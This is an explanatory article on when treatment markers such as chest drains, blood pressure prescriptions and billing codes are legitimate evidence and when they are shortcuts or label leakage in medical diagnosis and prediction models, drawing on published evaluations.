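# When treatment markers are valid evidence in diagnosis models and when they are shortcuts

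## The chest drain problem and the two ways to see it

A treatment marker is a visible or recorded sign that a clinician has acted on a patient, such as a tube in the chest, a drug order, or a pen line around a mole. Computer models that diagnose disease from images or health records often rely on these signs because patients who have them tend to have the disease. Researchers usually treat this reliance as a defect, though it may not always be one. The most frequently cited example comes from chest radiology.

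Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. It can arise spontaneously, after an injury or as a complication of a medical procedure, and it can partly or completely collapse the lung. Some forms lead to heart and lung failure if untreated, as *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* notes. Doctors usually look for pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, where the air shows as a black region along the edge of the lung. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube passed through the chest wall to let the air out. The tube shows on every chest X-ray the patient has until it is removed. Clinicians also use drains to remove fluid, so a drain alone does not prove that the patient had a pneumothorax.

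### How a classifier comes to depend on the tube

A radiograph classifier is a program that scores a film for a disease. Developers train a neural network on many thousands of labelled films, adjusting its internal weights until its scores match the labels. For the big public collections, language-processing software extracted the labels from reports that radiologists had written during care, and nobody reread the films. A report that mentions pneumothorax yields a positive label whether the patient arrived at the emergency department an hour ago or has been on a ward with a drain for three days. Training favours any pattern in the pixels that helps to match the label, and a drain is much easier to detect than a thin rim of air.

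Researchers mostly evaluate such classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It therefore depends on which diseased and healthy patients are in the test set, and this matters a lot for the chest drain problem.

### What the tests have found

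The result that later papers cite most comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). The paper tested a DenseNet-121, a standard image network of the period, which another researcher had already trained on CXR-14. This public collection has 112,120 frontal chest films from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, about what earlier work had reported. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's mistakes by eye and noticed that pneumothorax films without a drain were common among the missed cases, so the radiologist labelled the test films for drains.

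In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for those films and 0.77 for the ones without a drain. The positive predictive value, the share of the model's alarms that were correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The team called this hidden stratification, which happens when one label covers several kinds of patient and a good average hides a poor result on one kind. Here the model did worse on the patients it was most important to find, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a patient with a drain is already being treated. The team could easily imagine a regulator approving such a model because of its overall AUROC of 0.87.

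The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is only partly due to reliance on the chest drain. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and radiologists commonly miss them, as the team pointed out, so some of the gap would remain even for a model trained without any images of drains.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, tested whether the finding held on another public dataset, CheXpert. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and tested it on 300 films with pneumothorax and 300 films with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. They kept the films without pneumothorax the same and varied how many of the pneumothorax films showed drains. The AUROC was 0.85 when all of them did, 0.81 when half did, and 0.77 when none did. On films from CXR-14, the same models scored 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 films improved performance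 in every test, but on CheXpert it narrowed the gap between all drains and no drains only from about 10 points to 8. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging labelled the CheXpert drains, which suggests that drains are easy to spot.

Newer models mostly start from an encoder, a network that has already learned general features from large collections of images, often paired with the text of their reports. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on pneumothorax with and without drains. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a precision-recall measure when drains were present. The sixth performed no better than chance on pneumothorax in the main test, so its score had little room to drop without drains.

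One of the six was MedCLIP. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, August 2026) examined it layer by layer. The researchers froze the model's image network and attached 17 linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that each work from the network's internal state at one depth. They trained the probes on 69,625 films from CXR-14, the same collection as in 2020, and tested them on 25,596 others. The last probe, which supplies the final prediction, reached an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without.

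The gap of 0.028 probably does not measure the same thing as the earlier gap of 0.17, so the drop is not necessarily progress. A program could ignore the lungs entirely and give every film with a drain a score of 1 and every other film a score of 0. It would get a perfect 1 on a test that compares drained pneumothorax films with healthy films that have no drain, as in the work of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the healthy films by drain, so all films within a group have the same drain status. The same program would get 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. A model could therefore rely heavily on the drain and still show a small gap under that design.

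The drain labels add to the doubt. Software produced the labels for the films without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the team inspected were labeled "no drain" but contained one. The software also labeled 46% of the films without pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems very high and may mean that it labels other tubes as drains. Errors in both directions would mix films with and without drains and shrink any real difference between the two groups.

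The probes at intermediate depths gave more indirect evidence. Confidence stayed low for every group of films through the first 13 blocks. It then rose sharply for films with pneumothorax, and ended up higher for healthy films with a drain than for healthy films without one. The team took this as a sign of a shortcut, because earlier experiments with artificial red squares had found that small local cues emerge late in a network. This is suggestive at best, because pneumothorax is also a fairly local sign, and the pneumothorax films without drains showed the same late rise. The final probe's overconfidence on both groups is a clearer finding.

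A more direct test compares pneumothorax films that have no drain with healthy films that do. The drain-only program would score 0 on this test. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) ran this comparison on CheXpert. In the training films, drains were deliberately linked to disease, and 75% of the pneumothorax films had one. A DenseNet scored 0.995 where drain and disease agreed and 0.23 where they disagreed, so it usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. Two recent medical encoders relied on the drain less, but their scores still clearly fell, from 0.89 to 0.57 for MedSigLIP and from 0.90 to 0.64 for MedImageInsight. The test set held only 100 films, and the strength of the link was chosen for the experiment. These figures therefore give a sense of how heavily a model can rely on a drain, but they are little evidence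 of how heavily any product on the market does.

At least one commercial system seems not to rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a system trained on 124 separately labelled findings, including drains. Across 2,557 studies, its AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and its performance on patients without a drain was not worse by the 0.05 margin that the team had set as clinically significant. Vendor staff took part in the study, the test films came from the same population as the training films, and only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain. Still, the study is good evidence that a classifier's reliance on drains depends on how developers label the data and train the model.

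### Evidence, or an echo

Suppose, then, that a model does use the drain. There are two ways to see that.

On one view, the drain is evidence that a sensible reader would use. Clinicians put drains into people who have air or fluid around the lung, so a film with a drain is more likely to show a pneumothorax than a film without one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described the drain as a "non-causal image feature", and it does not cause the disease, but neither does the black region at the edge of the lung. Both are effects of the pneumothorax, though the drain is there only because a clinician decided to insert it. It is normal to infer a cause from its effects. The machine-learning benchmark paper *Spawrious* (2023) similarly concedes that such features in general "are not always harmful; even humans use context information to make decisions". Discarding the information can also make a model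 worse on some films. When Kina and Petersen corrected their DenseNet for the drain, its AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on the films where drain and disease disagreed, but fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on the films where they agreed. Someone whose patients nearly all resemble the films where they agreed might reasonably prefer the uncorrected model.

On the other view, the model repeats a diagnosis already made. A drain is usually there because somebody found the pneumothorax, often on an earlier film, and treated it. Seah and colleagues called the example "particularly dangerous" because good overall performance can mask poor performance on untreated patients, who gain most from a prompt diagnosis. Relying on the drain can also cause false alarms. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, found that 40% of an ordinary pneumothorax classifier's false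 alarms were on films with a drain, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no part. A clinician then identified the drain as the likely cause, and an AI coding agent retrained the model to depend on it less. On drain-free films from a hospital in Nagoya, the AUROC rose from 0.701 to 0.898. The agent also changed other parts of the training, so the drain may not explain the whole gain, but its size suggests that a model learns less about the lung when it can rely on an easy cue.

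People who hold these views can agree on every number above and still disagree about what the numbers should measure. Those who want the model to estimate whether a film contains a pneumothorax see the drain as relevant information, while those who want it to find patients the staff have missed think that patients the staff had already diagnosed inflate its measured performance.

### Four questions inside one word

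This literature usually calls the drain "spurious", but the word settles less than it seems to because it has several meanings. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, arising by chance or from some third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how 287 machine-learning papers used the word and found only 12 that used it in the causal sense. The most common meaning, found in 126 papers, was that a correlation would fail to generalize to new data. Another 104 papers used it for features irrelevant to the task, 80 for harmful features, and 53 for features a human would not use. These groups overlap because many papers used the word in more than one sense, and many never specified which they meant.

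One of these complaints can apply without the others. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The range of the tide does not cause the brightness of the night, but both follow the phase of the moon, so one reliably predicts the other. That correlation is spurious by the textbook definition but still useful for prediction. A drain could likewise be acceptable on one count and fail on another. When deciding about a particular model, it helps to replace the single word with four questions.

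The first is whether the marker is evidence for the question being asked. "Is there air around this lung now?" and "Does this patient have a pneumothorax that nobody has found?" are different questions, and a drain is different evidence for each.

It also matters whether the marker is present at prediction time, when the model runs in practice. Training films come from the whole of a patient's stay. If the hospital runs the model on the first film after arrival, doctors will not yet have inserted most of the drains that helped the model in testing.

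A marker may be present and relevant and still have an unstable link to disease, because doctors differ in which patients they give a drain. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when its link to the label does not hold where the model will be used, so the drain may be a shortcut at some hospitals and not at others.

Last, whether a treatment marker gives the user new information depends on who is reading the score. The marker exists only because a clinician chose to act, so it reflects that clinician's judgement. The doctor who put in a chest drain already knows that it is there and why, but a radiologist reading films of unfamiliar patients may know neither.

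Neither 0.94 nor 0.77 answers any of these by itself, and the sections that follow take them in turn.

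## Stating what the model is asked and for whom

The first step is to write down the question the model should answer by stating its target condition and intended use. The target condition is the exact state the model should detect, including when the patient must have it. The intended use is who will use the output, on which patients, when, and for which decision. The public collections behind most of the studies above supply neither. Each film has only a label, "pneumothorax", and researchers took that as the question.

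Companies that sell such software are more exact, at least about size. In the United States they need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records, one program cleared in 2020 is only for "moderate to large sized pneumothorax" on films from acute settings. Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* lists a minimum size of 5 mm.

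For drains, time matters more than size. A hypothetical patient arrives with a pneumothorax, gets a drain and recovers, and has four X-rays over that period.

| Film | Drain visible | Air present now | Has had a pneumothorax this stay | Has a pneumothorax that staff have not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An hour after the drain goes in | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
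| Day 2, lung re-expanded | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Day 4, drain out | No | No | Yes | No |

The last three columns are different target conditions. For "air present now", the drain does not help sort this patient's films, because one film with a drain shows air and the other does not. It still helps across a whole hospital, where most films without a drain come from people who never had a pneumothorax. For "has had a pneumothorax", the drain is strong evidence, weakened only because some patients have a drain for fluid. For "has a pneumothorax that staff have not found", the drain is evidence against the condition but does not rule it out, since a patient with a drain on the left can develop a new pneumothorax on the right.

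### Five uses of one model

Imagine a hospital with a single pneumothorax model that relies partly on the drain, and five groups of staff who want to use it.

The emergency department wants the model to flag unread films for urgent reading. *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Reads Chest X-Rays Approved by FDA*, an announcement from the University of California, San Francisco, describes software that checks films taken at the bedside and moves any with a detected pneumothorax to the top of the radiologist's queue. Without that flag, the diagnosis can take many hours. The patients are everyone whose film nobody has read yet, including new arrivals and people on their fifth day with a drain. The radiologist has not opened the film, so they would not know about the drain. But the model is meant to help decide whom to look at first, and the drain shows that a colleague has already examined and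 treated the patient.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in four of every five pneumothorax films in CXR-14. If drains were as common in a hospital's queue, a model that was equally sensitive with and without a drain would give the same share of its correct flags to patients already under treatment, and each of those films would push another one back. An emergency queue probably has fewer drains, but a drain is still evidence of air and poor evidence of urgency. Drains sometimes block or slip, which puts the patient in danger again, but the model needs to detect that from the air, since working drains also appear on the film.

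A usable statement for this group might be: "air at least 5 mm wide on this film, in an adult with no drain on that side, for a radiologist choosing which unread film to open next". Under that wording, no case has a drain on the side in question.

The radiology department wants a second check after its radiologists have read the films. The patients are the same, but the user now knows much more, having seen the film, the drain and usually the doctor's request. The target condition is air that the radiologist missed. An alarm based on the drain repeats something the radiologist has already taken into account, so treating it as new would count the same evidence twice.

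The reader named in the statement matters a lot. GE's Critical Care Suite was cleared in 2023 for triage and as an aid that shows its result while the clinician reads the film. The FDA summary, reproduced by Innolitics, includes a test with ten readers and 400 films. With the software's help, the radiologists' AUROC rose by 2.4 points, with a margin of error from −1.0 to 5.7. The AUROC of the emergency doctors, internists and nurse practitioners rose by 17.5 points. The summary does not report these gains separately for films with and without a drain, so it can't be used to work out how much of the improvement came on films where the reader could already see one.

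The chest ward wants to follow patients who already have a drain. Every film in this group shows one, so its presence cannot distinguish a lung that has re-expanded from one that has not. A model that relies on it will tend to flag a patient on day 2 as well as day 1, which could keep them in hospital with a drain they no longer need. Staff need to know whether air remains and whether there is more or less than yesterday. They also want to know whether the drain has moved, so its position is still informative. The test set for this group should contain only patients with drains.

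The research office wants to label an archive to find everyone who had a pneumothorax in the last ten years. Nobody is waiting for treatment, and the user knows nothing about the individual patients. The question is about the past, so a drain is valid evidence. It is not sufficient on its own because some drains are placed to remove fluid, so the office would do well to combine it with the reports. The billing office has a similar task, but if it charges for inserting drains, it is looking for the drain itself.

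Archive labels become a risk when another team trains a triage model on them. The day 2 film from the table is then a positive example with a drain and no air, and the new model learns that a drain means pneumothorax.

The intensive care unit wants to predict outcomes, such as which patients will die or need a ventilator within a week. The patients are those in the unit at the time of prediction, and the user is usually the team that put in the drain. The drain is evidence that the patient was ill enough to need it, which raises the expected risk, and that the patient has received a treatment that helps, which lowers it. A model can use both facts to predict well as long as doctors keep treating patients the same way, but it cannot be used to decide who should get a drain. If drained patients seldom deteriorate, the model will score them as low risk, and a doctor who withheld the drain because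 of that score would be withholding the treatment that made the risk low.

### What cleared products state

Most FDA-cleared pneumothorax software is for the first of these uses, and the manufacturers' public summaries follow a similar pattern. The FDA cleared *Annalise Enterprise* in April 2025 for use by "trained clinicians" qualified to interpret chest X-rays, in patients aged 22 or older (FDA, 2025). It helps them prioritize films, but they may not use it alone to make clinical decisions or rule out a finding. The summary does not mention chest tubes.

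For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, the same summary includes a warning that scarring may cause more false alarms. For spinal fractures, it specifies that the software is for the worklists of clinicians who run bone health and fracture programmes. It has no such note for pneumothorax, though the form had space for one.

The summary for qXR-PTX-PE, which the FDA cleared in August 2023, comes slightly closer to mentioning chest tubes. It lists "presence of hardware" among the complications in the test films, but doesn't explain what the hardware was or report results for those films. The 2023 summary for Critical Care Suite doesn't mention chest tubes either, although that product falls under a stricter rule for software that helps with the diagnosis itself. The rule requires the labelling to include situations in which the device may fail, for example "for certain subpopulations".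 The manuals that customers receive are longer than these public summaries, so they may include a warning about chest tubes.

The most informative summary is for CXRDetectAI, which the FDA (2026) cleared in July. The software marks frontal chest films of adults as "critical" or "routine" for the radiologist's worklist. The summary contains nothing on chest tubes or on whether a patient is already under treatment, but it does report results for 221 test films with "medical devices". On these, the AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.945, compared with 0.979 on all 839 films. Specificity, the share of healthy films that the software correctly does not flag, was 89.7%, compared with 96.8%.

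Those percentages and the size of the group fit only one split, with 134 device films showing a pneumothorax and 87 showing none. So 71% of all the pneumothorax films showed a device, compared with 13% of the others. A program that looked only for devices would reach an AUROC of about 0.79 on this test.

The software clearly does much more than that, since it scored 0.945 in a group where every film has a device. It also found 53 of the 56 pneumothoraces on films without a device. Its weakness is false alarms, which it raised on 9 of the 87 healthy films with a device (10%) and 12 of the 562 without one (2%). The manufacturer attributes the false alarms to hardware that resembles disease on the film.

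Only 23 of the 190 pneumothoraces were smaller than 3 cm, so the test provides little evidence about subtle cases. The summary doesn't define "medical devices", and in one place it uses the term "implanted-device" for these films, which suggests pacemakers. It seems unlikely that 71% of people with a pneumothorax have an implant, so temporary tubes and lines probably make up much of the group. It is unknown how many of these were chest drains. A hospital that wants to buy the model to follow drained patients would have to ask the manufacturer or run the test on its own films.

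### How report labels blur the question

Stating the target condition is useful only if the labels match it. Labels taken from radiology reports often do not, because the radiologist knows more than the film shows. When reading the day 2 film of the invented patient above, the radiologist also has the earlier films and the doctor's request. The report might read "drain in place, pneumothorax has resolved" or "known pneumothorax, drain unchanged". Software that turns reports into labels has to work out which of these means air is present today, and even a human reader would be unsure about the second. As a result, a patient who has had a pneumothorax can be labelled as having air present now.

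*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues, 2023) compared the text-mined labels of CXR-14 with three sets of labels that experts made by looking at the same films. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was moderate at best, and it was slight or absent for pneumonia and several other conditions.

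Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, ran a cleaner comparison of 650 films with their reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the films without any history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants also labelled the reports without seeing the films. Across 12 conditions, 59% of the findings positive on the films were negative in the reports, and 40% of those positive in the reports were negative on the films.

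The direction of the disagreement between reports and film labels depended on the condition. For consolidation, where fluid or cells fill the air spaces of the lung, 63% of the positive reports had no matching positive label from the film. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to missing history. Radiologists normally use what they know about the patient to decide whether a white patch is consolidation or something less specific, but the readers who labeled the films didn't have that information.

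The choice of reference labels affected the models' scores. The team tested a range of chest X-ray classifiers against both sets of labels, and the average AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 against the film labels and 0.71 against the report labels. The choice also affected how the models ranked. Among image-and-text models that the team had trained further on hospital data, the two sets of labels gave almost unrelated rankings for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), with a rank correlation of 0.21. For pleural effusion, where the two kinds of label agree better, the correlation across all models was 0.96.

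Pneumothorax was too rare in these films for the team to analyse, so we can't use this study to estimate the size of the effect for drains. It is still reasonable to expect one. If reports keep listing the diagnosis after the air has gone, a model that relies on the tube will score better on labels taken from those reports, and a buyer who uses such labels to compare products may choose the wrong one.

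Labels from films are imperfect. The two Cambridge consultants agreed much less on films than on reports, with a kappa of only 0.15 for atelectasis on films. Labels from reports were more consistent, but two people can agree perfectly about what a report means and still be answering a different question from the one the model is asked. A radiologist who reads a film without its history can also still see the drain, and may well call a doubtful edge beside it a pneumothorax, in which case the reference standard itself depends on the marker. A CT scan from about the same time would show more reliably whether air is present, but few patients have one, and those who do are often sicker than the rest.

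### Labels that treatment helps to define

Treatment gets into the label by accident in the drain example, but some labels include it on purpose. Health surveys commonly count people as having hypertension if their blood pressure is above a threshold, often 140/90, or if they take medication to lower it. Without the medication condition, the surveys would miss patients whose medication keeps their pressure below the threshold.

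A model with access to the medication list can reproduce much of that label without learning anything about blood pressure. This is fine for a researcher estimating how many people in a region have hypertension, but useless for a clinic looking for undiagnosed patients, since everyone on tablets already knows they have it. The clinic should leave treated patients out of both the target condition and the test.

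Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder case. The current definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected or confirmed infection together with failing organs, which doctors measure with a points system called SOFA. Because hospital records seldom state when clinicians first suspected an infection, researchers infer the time from the first dose of antibiotics and the first blood sample sent for culture, so the label depends partly on treatment.

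In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) modelled the sepsis labels of 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, using a simple type of model that adds up one curve for each input. With suspected infection as its only input, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in the label, while the other measurements without it accounted for 6%. Almost every patient with a suspected infection in this unit also had failing organs, so the label came close to meaning "a clinician suspects infection". An early-warning tool has to work before anyone suspects infection, when this input is "no" for every patient.

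They tried the same thing with the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A neural network with 43 inputs predicted the score with 97% accuracy. When the researchers removed bilirubin at test time, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76%, about what always predicting 0 would achieve. The network had learned the scoring rule but not how to estimate the score from its other inputs.

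Hagmann and colleagues call such inputs defining features. They are easy to confuse with label leakage, which is the presence among a model's inputs of information about the answer that it should not have for its intended use. A feature is defining because of how somebody built the label, and it leaks because of how somebody plans to use the model. Bilirubin defines the liver score in both of these cases: a program that fills in the score from blood results, and a program that should warn of liver failure before the blood test. It leaks only in the second. (A program of the first kind does not need machine learning, since the rule is a short table.)

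Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, found the same confusion in autism research. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95% on two public datasets of screening questionnaires. But in the toddler data, the label was whether the questionnaire score was above 3, and the models had the questionnaire answers as inputs. Without those answers, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.766 from details such as age, sex and family history. Using the answers to calculate a screening score is valid, but it was wrong to present the result as a prediction of autism, because the label was a screening result rather than a clinician's diagnosis.

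Removing a defining feature from the inputs does not correct the label. If a developer deletes the antibiotic data from a sepsis model's inputs, patients whose infection nobody suspected are still labelled healthy in training, so the model still learns to predict what clinicians suspected. Similarly, if a pneumothorax model is trained on labels from reports, painting over the drain on every film would remove the cue but leave the day 2 film labelled positive.

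If the model is asked whether air is present now, only the air defines the condition. The drain is a shortcut when the model is meant to find patients whom staff have missed, because it reveals a diagnosis they have already made. It is ordinary evidence when a researcher is searching an archive. If the model is asked to find pneumothorax treated with a drain, as a billing office might well want, the drain is part of the definition.

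Hagmann and colleagues offer a practical way to catch defining features. They look for the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the label almost perfectly, then check whether every other input stops contributing once that set is in the model. Doing this on images requires a list of which films show a drain, which most public collections lack. Such a list is inexpensive to make. Damgaard and colleagues had two people without medical training label the drains in 3,543 pneumothorax films from CXR-14, and a detector trained on those labels reached an AUROC of about 0.9 against a radiologist's labels.

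## Checking whether the marker exists at prediction time

Once a team has settled what the model should detect and for whom, the next step is to check whether each treatment marker is available when the model runs. A model can use only what the hospital's systems hold at that moment. Developers, however, build models from finished records, which include everything from the triage nurse's first reading to the discharge letter. A model that should give a warning on day 1 can therefore learn from something a doctor wrote on day 5.

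The usual safeguard against this kind of label leakage is the "no time machine" rule, which admits only information available when the model runs. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (Davis, Matheny and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule as common advice and argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance. The chest drain example shows why, but the rule still catches many errors and is the place to start.

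*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns the rule into a test that a program can run. An input passes if t_input ≤ t_pred, where t_input is the time its information became available and t_pred is the task's prediction time. An input calculated from several others passes only if all its sources do. The program also rejects any calculated input with undeclared sources, because a harmless-looking "risk score" may contain the length of the hospital stay.

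### Going through the inputs one by one

Comparing the marker's time with the prediction time is trivial once both are known, so finding them takes most of the work. For example, a model might be meant to estimate the chance of a pneumothorax when a patient's first chest film reaches the system at 14:00.

| Input | When the hospital's system holds it | Passes at 14:00? |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 13:20, at registration | Yes |
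| Oxygen level at triage | 13:25 | Yes |
| Doctor's X-ray request: "chest pain, pneumothorax?" | 13:40 | Yes |
| The film | 14:00 | Yes |
| Blood gas result from a sample taken at 13:50 | 14:20 | No |
| Order for a chest drain | 15:10 | No |
| Radiologist's report | 16:00 | No |
| Total days with a drain | Day 4, when the drain comes out | No |
| Diagnosis code for pneumothorax | After discharge | No |

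The blood gas result is the easiest to get wrong. A nurse drew the sample before 14:00, so a database that lists results by sampling time would make the result look available. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, advise developers to use the time the record system stored each item. They also advise teams to fix the prediction time before choosing inputs, and to publish a short statement of where each type of variable comes from and when it becomes known.

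The "total days" row has a close parallel in research on urinary catheter infections. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias in their choice of predictors. Most of the models were nominally for use around the time of admission or catheter insertion, yet seven final models included the number of days the catheter stayed in, which nobody knows on the day of insertion. In one report, the duration was 21 days for infected patients and 7 for the others. A reviewer has to examine each fact about a device separately, because the presence of a catheter would pass the check but its duration would not.

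Leakage can also come from how developers cut records into training examples. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common case. For patients with sepsis, developers use the records from admission to onset, but for patients who never had it, they use the whole stay. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the second group, and the model learns to treat them as signs of health. Each event may have a correct timestamp, so checking only the input list would miss the problem. Developers need to choose comparable prediction times for both groups.

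Written notes need the same check. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper about AI in critical care, points out that words about comfort care or family meetings often record a decision that staff have already made. A model that relies on those words is then detecting the decision rather than predicting the death. The paper recommends checking that every note was written before the prediction, and reporting results again without the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission. It acknowledges that leaving out those hours may also remove the most useful warnings.

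### Codes that coders finalise after discharge

Using diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing, is probably the best-documented violation of the rule. Staff can revise the codes during a stay and finalise them only after the patient has left. Ramadan and colleagues tested how well such codes alone could predict death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and gave three types of model only the codes from the same admission. The AUROCs were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other data from the record.

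In the simplest of the three models, the most influential codes were cardiac arrest, which multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, brain death, which multiplied them by 113, and an encounter for palliative care, which multiplied them by 98. The palliative care code is a treatment marker because it records how clinicians chose to care for the patient. The other two models also relied heavily on a code for a do-not-resuscitate order.

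The team then looked at 100 frequently cited studies that had built prediction models from MIMIC data. Of these, 92 predicted something within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used the diagnosis codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against this. The experiment shows how well the codes predict by themselves, but not how much the models in each of the 37 studies relied on them. Some codes would be legitimate inputs in real use, such as one for a chronic condition recorded at an earlier visit, provided the model takes it from that earlier record.

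A "present on admission" flag means that the patient had the condition on arrival, whether or not anyone knew about it then. For example, a radiologist might notice on day 2 that the first film had shown a small pneumothorax. The diagnosis would correctly get the flag, but a model running on day 1 could not have had that diagnosis as an input. Bao and colleagues treat flagged diagnoses as available at admission in data from 12 Chinese hospitals, but Ramadan and colleagues warn that in the United States coders add the flag after assigning the codes.

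Leakage of this kind is easy to overlook when a paper reports only AUROC. On 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions, Bao and colleagues compared a model with and without late laboratory results, length of stay and procedures. These late inputs raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.38. The second measure depends on the share of the model's alarms that are correct. It can change a lot when the outcome is rare, and only 2% of these patients died.

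### The hypertension dispute

The best-known argument about whether a treatment marker counts as leakage concerns blood pressure drugs. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) described a model that was trained on statewide health records and reached an AUROC of 0.870 on data from the following year. According to *Data leakage*, a lesson from the library of the University of California, Santa Barbara, the model had 80 inputs, and its developers reported that it was already in use in Maine.

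Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) objected in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, a letter to the same journal. The original article had highlighted predictors such as demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness, but five of the six most important inputs in its appendix ranking were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure.

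According to the letter, the model might mostly be finding people who already had hypertension but whose records lacked the diagnosis at the start. A doctor could identify these people from their prescriptions without a model. If so, the high AUROC would also make it look easier than it is to predict hypertension in people who do not yet have it.

The letter showed how large such an effect can be by using real data on patients with COVID-19 to predict who would enter intensive care. With mechanical ventilation among the predictors, the AUROC was 0.76 and the precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.49. Without ventilation, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and the precision to 0.17. Ventilation usually starts only after a patient has entered intensive care, so a record of it usually means that the predicted outcome has already happened.

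Ye and colleagues never published a reply. An editorial notice below the letter states that the corresponding author did not respond to the journal's invitation. The letter asked for a new AUROC without the leakage but did not include a rerun of the model, so the size of the inflation is unknown. The ranking cannot be used to determine it, because other inputs may partly replace the drugs once they are removed.

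The objection is convincing, but the letter's two examples are different errors. Ventilation fails the no-time-machine rule because it normally comes after the event the model should predict. The drugs probably pass, since prescriptions written before the prediction would be available to the model. But someone who has taken lisinopril for years to control blood pressure cannot develop hypertension for the first time next year, and so does not belong in the cohort.

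Deleting the drugs from the inputs would not be enough, as with the antibiotics in sepsis models. The developers should first remove patients who already have the disease. But doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for other conditions, such as lisinopril for heart failure and amlodipine for angina. For patients who take them for those reasons, the prescription could be a legitimate predictor.

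### Who decides which inputs are legitimate

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made the blood pressure drug case a standard example in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. The case illustrates one of these types, in which a model uses features that are "not legitimate".

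One argument against using hypertension drugs to predict hypertension is that the model would not have this information for a new patient. This is doubtful, since a clinic often knows what a patient takes. A stronger argument, which doesn't depend on when the information becomes available, is that if the clinic does know, the prediction becomes trivial.

Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage concern how researchers separate or choose their training and test data. They gave no subcategories for legitimacy, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field and can depend heavily on the problem. Instead, they ask researchers to list the suitable features and justify each one with domain expertise. Their "model info sheet" has 21 questions covering this and the other types. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) later included leakage in *REFORMS*,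 a broader checklist of 32 items agreed by 19 researchers, which authors can complete and referees can request. A completed form gives a clinician a specific claim to dispute, though it does not prove that an input is acceptable.

The letter on hypertension similarly argued that no statistical method can detect leakage. This is a little too strong, since methods like the one Hagmann and colleagues proposed can flag suspicious inputs. But a leaking input and an excellent legitimate one look the same in the data, because both correlate strongly with the label. To tell them apart, someone has to know how each input got into the record and what the user will do with the result.

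The letter's test for leaking features works badly for diagnosis because it describes a leaking feature as a consequence of the outcome. A model that forecasts next year's disease should not use consequences of that disease as inputs. But a diagnostic model detects a disease that is already present, and almost all the available evidence is a consequence of that disease, including the air on the film.

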